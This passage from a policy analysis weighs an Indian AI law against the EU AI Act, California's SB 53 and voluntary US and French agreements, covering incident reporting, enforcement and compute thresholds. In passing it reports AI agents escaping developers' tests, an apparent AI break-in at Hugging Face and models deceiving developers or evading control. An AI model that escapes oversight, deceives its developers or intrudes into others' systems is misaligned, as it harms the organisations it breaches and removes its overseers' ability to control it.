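The guidelines found in 2025 that India did not need a separate law "at this stage", which left open the possibility of one later. In July, Krishnan presented the existing rules as adequate for the first problems but not for the new ones, which fits this reading. The ministry's September statement that it saw no reason to pause India's AI work is also compatible with a new law, since a government can encourage research and still regulate the results.

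But the guidelines had also recommended a governance group and an expert committee to study emerging risks. According to Nadkarni, the government set up both in April 2026 and named the first the AI Governance and Economic Group. EconoTimes notes that Vaishnaw did not say what had prompted his new position, so nobody outside the government can tell whether either body influenced it. The guidelines allowed for his conclusion, but he did not publish the review they envisaged.

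Without a stated reason for the law, it will be hard to judge whether the proposals fit the problem. Nadkarni cites an IBM report that classified 26% of malicious data breaches in India as AI-generated. If such breaches are the reason, the law should probably concentrate on cyber defence and on the criminals. If the reason is the agents that escaped from developers' tests in the summer, the law needs to place duties on developers.

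### What Europe and California require

The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) already impose duties on developers of frontier models. Both laws identify these models partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can add others | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
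| Companies covered | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market | All developers of such models, with most duties reserved for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model from theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; protect whistleblowers |
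| Incidents | Report serious ones to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | Report critical ones to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Status | Duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026, with older models exempt until August 2027 | In force since January 2026 |

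The European law is much stronger than California's SB 53. A developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. The European Commission can also restrict or recall a model in the EU. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own safety rules, so a company with weak rules can comply fairly easily.

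Both address catastrophic risk more directly than anything in India. SB 53 defines it as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with biological weapons and a model evading the control of its developer or user. In Europe, developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists loss of control as one of four risks they must always assess.

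Neither law requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. Their reporting rules also have gaps that an Indian drafter should avoid. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer can count without causing either. No injuries have been reported from the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI may not have had to report it in California. A rule that covered any unauthorised entry into an outside organisation's systems would be clearer and more useful to future victims.

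### What India gains from other countries' rules

India already benefits from these laws without having passed one. Suppose a developer tests a new model to comply with European law, finds that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and retrains it to refuse. The developer could still sell the old version in India, but running two versions would cost more and risk a scandal, so Indian users would almost certainly get the safer one. Protecting the model's weights to comply with these laws also benefits India, since there is usually only one set to protect. Scholars call this spread of European rules the Brussels effect.

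Under California's law, companies also publish documents that officials in Delhi can read for free. All of this costs Indian companies very little, which is the best argument for leaving the regulation of frontier models to other governments. The argument is good but limited.

It works only for things a developer does once for all its markets, which does not include reporting incidents. California's emergency office may pass reports on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but SB 53 does not list foreign governments. The reports are also exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised yearly summaries. Indian officials may be able to see a trend in these, but they will come too late to help an Indian bank that an AI agent has just broken into. The 24-hour rule is more promising, because a "suitable authority" could arguably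 be Indian if the people in danger were in India, although only California could enforce the rule.

Testing is also partly local. The European duty concerns systemic risks in the EU, so a developer can meet it without testing its model in Indian languages or against Indian systems.

India has no say over release either. If the Commission restricts a model in Europe, the developer can keep selling it in India. A frontier developer can also avoid the European duties by staying out of Europe, and could then sell its model to Indians without the European tests. In 2024, Meta chose not to release a multimodal version of its Llama model in Europe, citing uncertainty about regulation.

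### American and French voluntary agreements

The US government has arranged something closer to pre-deployment testing. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let American officials evaluate new models before public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The officials look for cybersecurity, misuse and national security risks. If they find a dangerous flaw and the company fixes it, Indian users of the model are safer too.

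India has no right to the results, however, and may not know what the officials test for. In September, American advocates complained to President Trump in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government had not published its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. An Indian regulator can hardly rely on the framework if it is not public.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Better internal controls would help India much as European testing does, and an auditor's work would help more if the findings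 were public.

Indian industry experts quoted by Deccan Chronicle did not want India to copy the accord, and they disagreed about whether voluntary measures could ever be enough. A copy would be weaker in India because MeitY cannot threaten companies as the White House can. When the White House asks an American company for a voluntary promise, the company knows the same government can cut off its foreign customers with one order, as it did to Anthropic in June.

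The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, may be more useful to India. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear whether India was one of the six. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. India does not get such alerts from the European and Californian laws, so it should join if it has not already. Google and Meta did not sign, which would leave a large gap in any warning system.

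### Could India enforce a law of its own?

*The door is open*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, urged the government to shape AI safety in a way that would set an example for emerging economies. The more specific Indian proposals differ in how well they would work against a company that has an office in Bengaluru but operates almost entirely from California.

| Proposal | Enforcement against a developer with few assets in India |
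|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports (Ravindran and Joshi) | Possible while it sells in India, but officials may never learn of an incident it hides |
| Testing duties that rise with a model's capabilities (Ajay Kumar) | Possible as a condition of sale, if India has people who can check the results |
| A regulator that can delay unsafe releases (Padmanabhuni) | Possible for sales in India, but not for internal use or releases abroad |
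| A licence for access to frontier models (raised by Kulkarni) | Fairly easy if the licence binds Indian organisations |
| Standby powers to impose duties quickly (Mohanty and Sahu) | Depends on the duty |
| Binding rules for companies that use AI (Mangalwedhe) | Easy, but affects the developer only through its customers' contracts |

Fines are the obvious penalty but the hardest to collect. Suppose India fines an American developer ₹500 crore (somewhat under $60 million) and the developer's Indian subsidiary owns ₹20 crore in cash and equipment. The government can seize those assets, but it would struggle to collect the rest in the United States, because American courts do not normally enforce foreign fines.

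The money that Indian customers owe a foreign developer is easier to reach. From 2016 to 2025, India collected a tax on online advertising, the equalisation levy, by making Indian businesses deduct it from their payments to foreign companies. An AI law could similarly order large customers to withhold what they owe a developer until it has paid its fine. This would work quite well if the developer sells to banks and software firms, but would hardly work if its Indian users pay nothing.

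Krishnan described two cases in July, according to Kumar. Many providers of virtual private networks refuse to register in India but still serve Indians from other countries, and the government has not found a good answer. When people used Chinese apps to disable battery-powered vehicles remotely, the government asked Google and Apple, which both do a great deal of business in India, to remove three apps from their stores. It did not need to reach the apps' makers.

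India has more leverage over a frontier developer than over a small VPN company, because the developer wants Indian corporate customers and may want Indian data centres. The developer also depends on app stores, and often on cloud companies, that the government can instruct. India could therefore probably enforce a condition of sale, such as a requirement to report incidents. It could not enforce a rule about what happens in a Californian laboratory if the developer was willing to leave India.

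The most practical frontier rule might be a short one requiring any developer that sells a model in India and reports an incident to California or the EU to send CERT-In the same report on the same day. It could also require developers to warn CERT-In about break-ins at Indian organisations. Forwarding a report would take an hour's work. Developers would reasonably want a promise of confidentiality, and American export controls might limit some of the technical details they could share. The rule would not require any testing, and India would need evaluators before it could add that requirement.

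Some of this can start without Parliament. Vaishnaw said on 8 October that the government would choose a panel of companies allowed to bid for its AI contracts. The government could require safety evidence from companies joining the panel, which would be simpler than writing the requirement into each tender, but it would apply only to sales to government.

A law would also limit what officials can do. Nadkarni reports that MeitY's notices to WhatsApp about a planned username feature raised the question of whether the ministry was using safe harbour to approve products before launch. The March 2024 advisory on AI models raised a similar concern. If India wants a say before products are released, companies deserve to know which products need approval, who decides and how to appeal.

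### Start-ups and thresholds

The usual objection to an AI law is that it would hurt Indian start-ups more than foreign developers. OpenAI can hire many lawyers, but a 15-person company in Pune may have to choose between hiring a compliance officer and another engineer.

This objection largely fails for frontier duties if they apply only above a training-compute threshold. A modern training chip running at a realistic 40% of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The government had allocated 9.3 million GPU hours by July 2026. If all 237 supported projects used their hours to train a single model, the total would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the European threshold and about an eighth of the Californian one. An average project gets less than 1% of what it would need to reach even the European threshold.

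This could change. Vaishnaw told the same 8 October audience that the government wanted 10,000 more GPUs under a five-year supply agreement, with a first tender for 5,000. A company that used all 10,000 for a year would pass the Californian threshold too. But with that much public computing power, it would no longer be a struggling start-up, and there would be good reason to ask it for a safety test.

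California counts the revenue of affiliated companies. If India did the same, a small laboratory owned by Tata or Reliance would not qualify for a revenue exemption and would have to rely on the compute threshold instead. Many Indian start-ups also adapt foreign models instead of training their own. The European Commission's guidance generally treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. India would need a similar rule, or a start-up that adapted a DeepSeek model to improve its Tamil could face the same duties as a frontier developer.

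Compute is only a rough measure of danger, since a small model trained on biological data might help a poisoner more than a large one trained on novels. Ajay Kumar's capability thresholds would track danger more closely. But a company has to test its model to learn whether it crosses a capability threshold, and testing is the main expense. India could use compute to decide which general-purpose developers must test, and capability to decide what they must do about the results. Specialised biological models would need a separate rule.

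The start-up objection is stronger against a law on AI use, the kind Vaishnaw has mostly talked about, than against a law on frontier models. A duty to prevent deepfakes applies to whoever offers the tool, and a voice-cloning start-up in Bengaluru can cause that harm with a model far below any compute threshold. To comply, the start-up would need filters, labels and someone to answer complaints at night, all of which Google already has.
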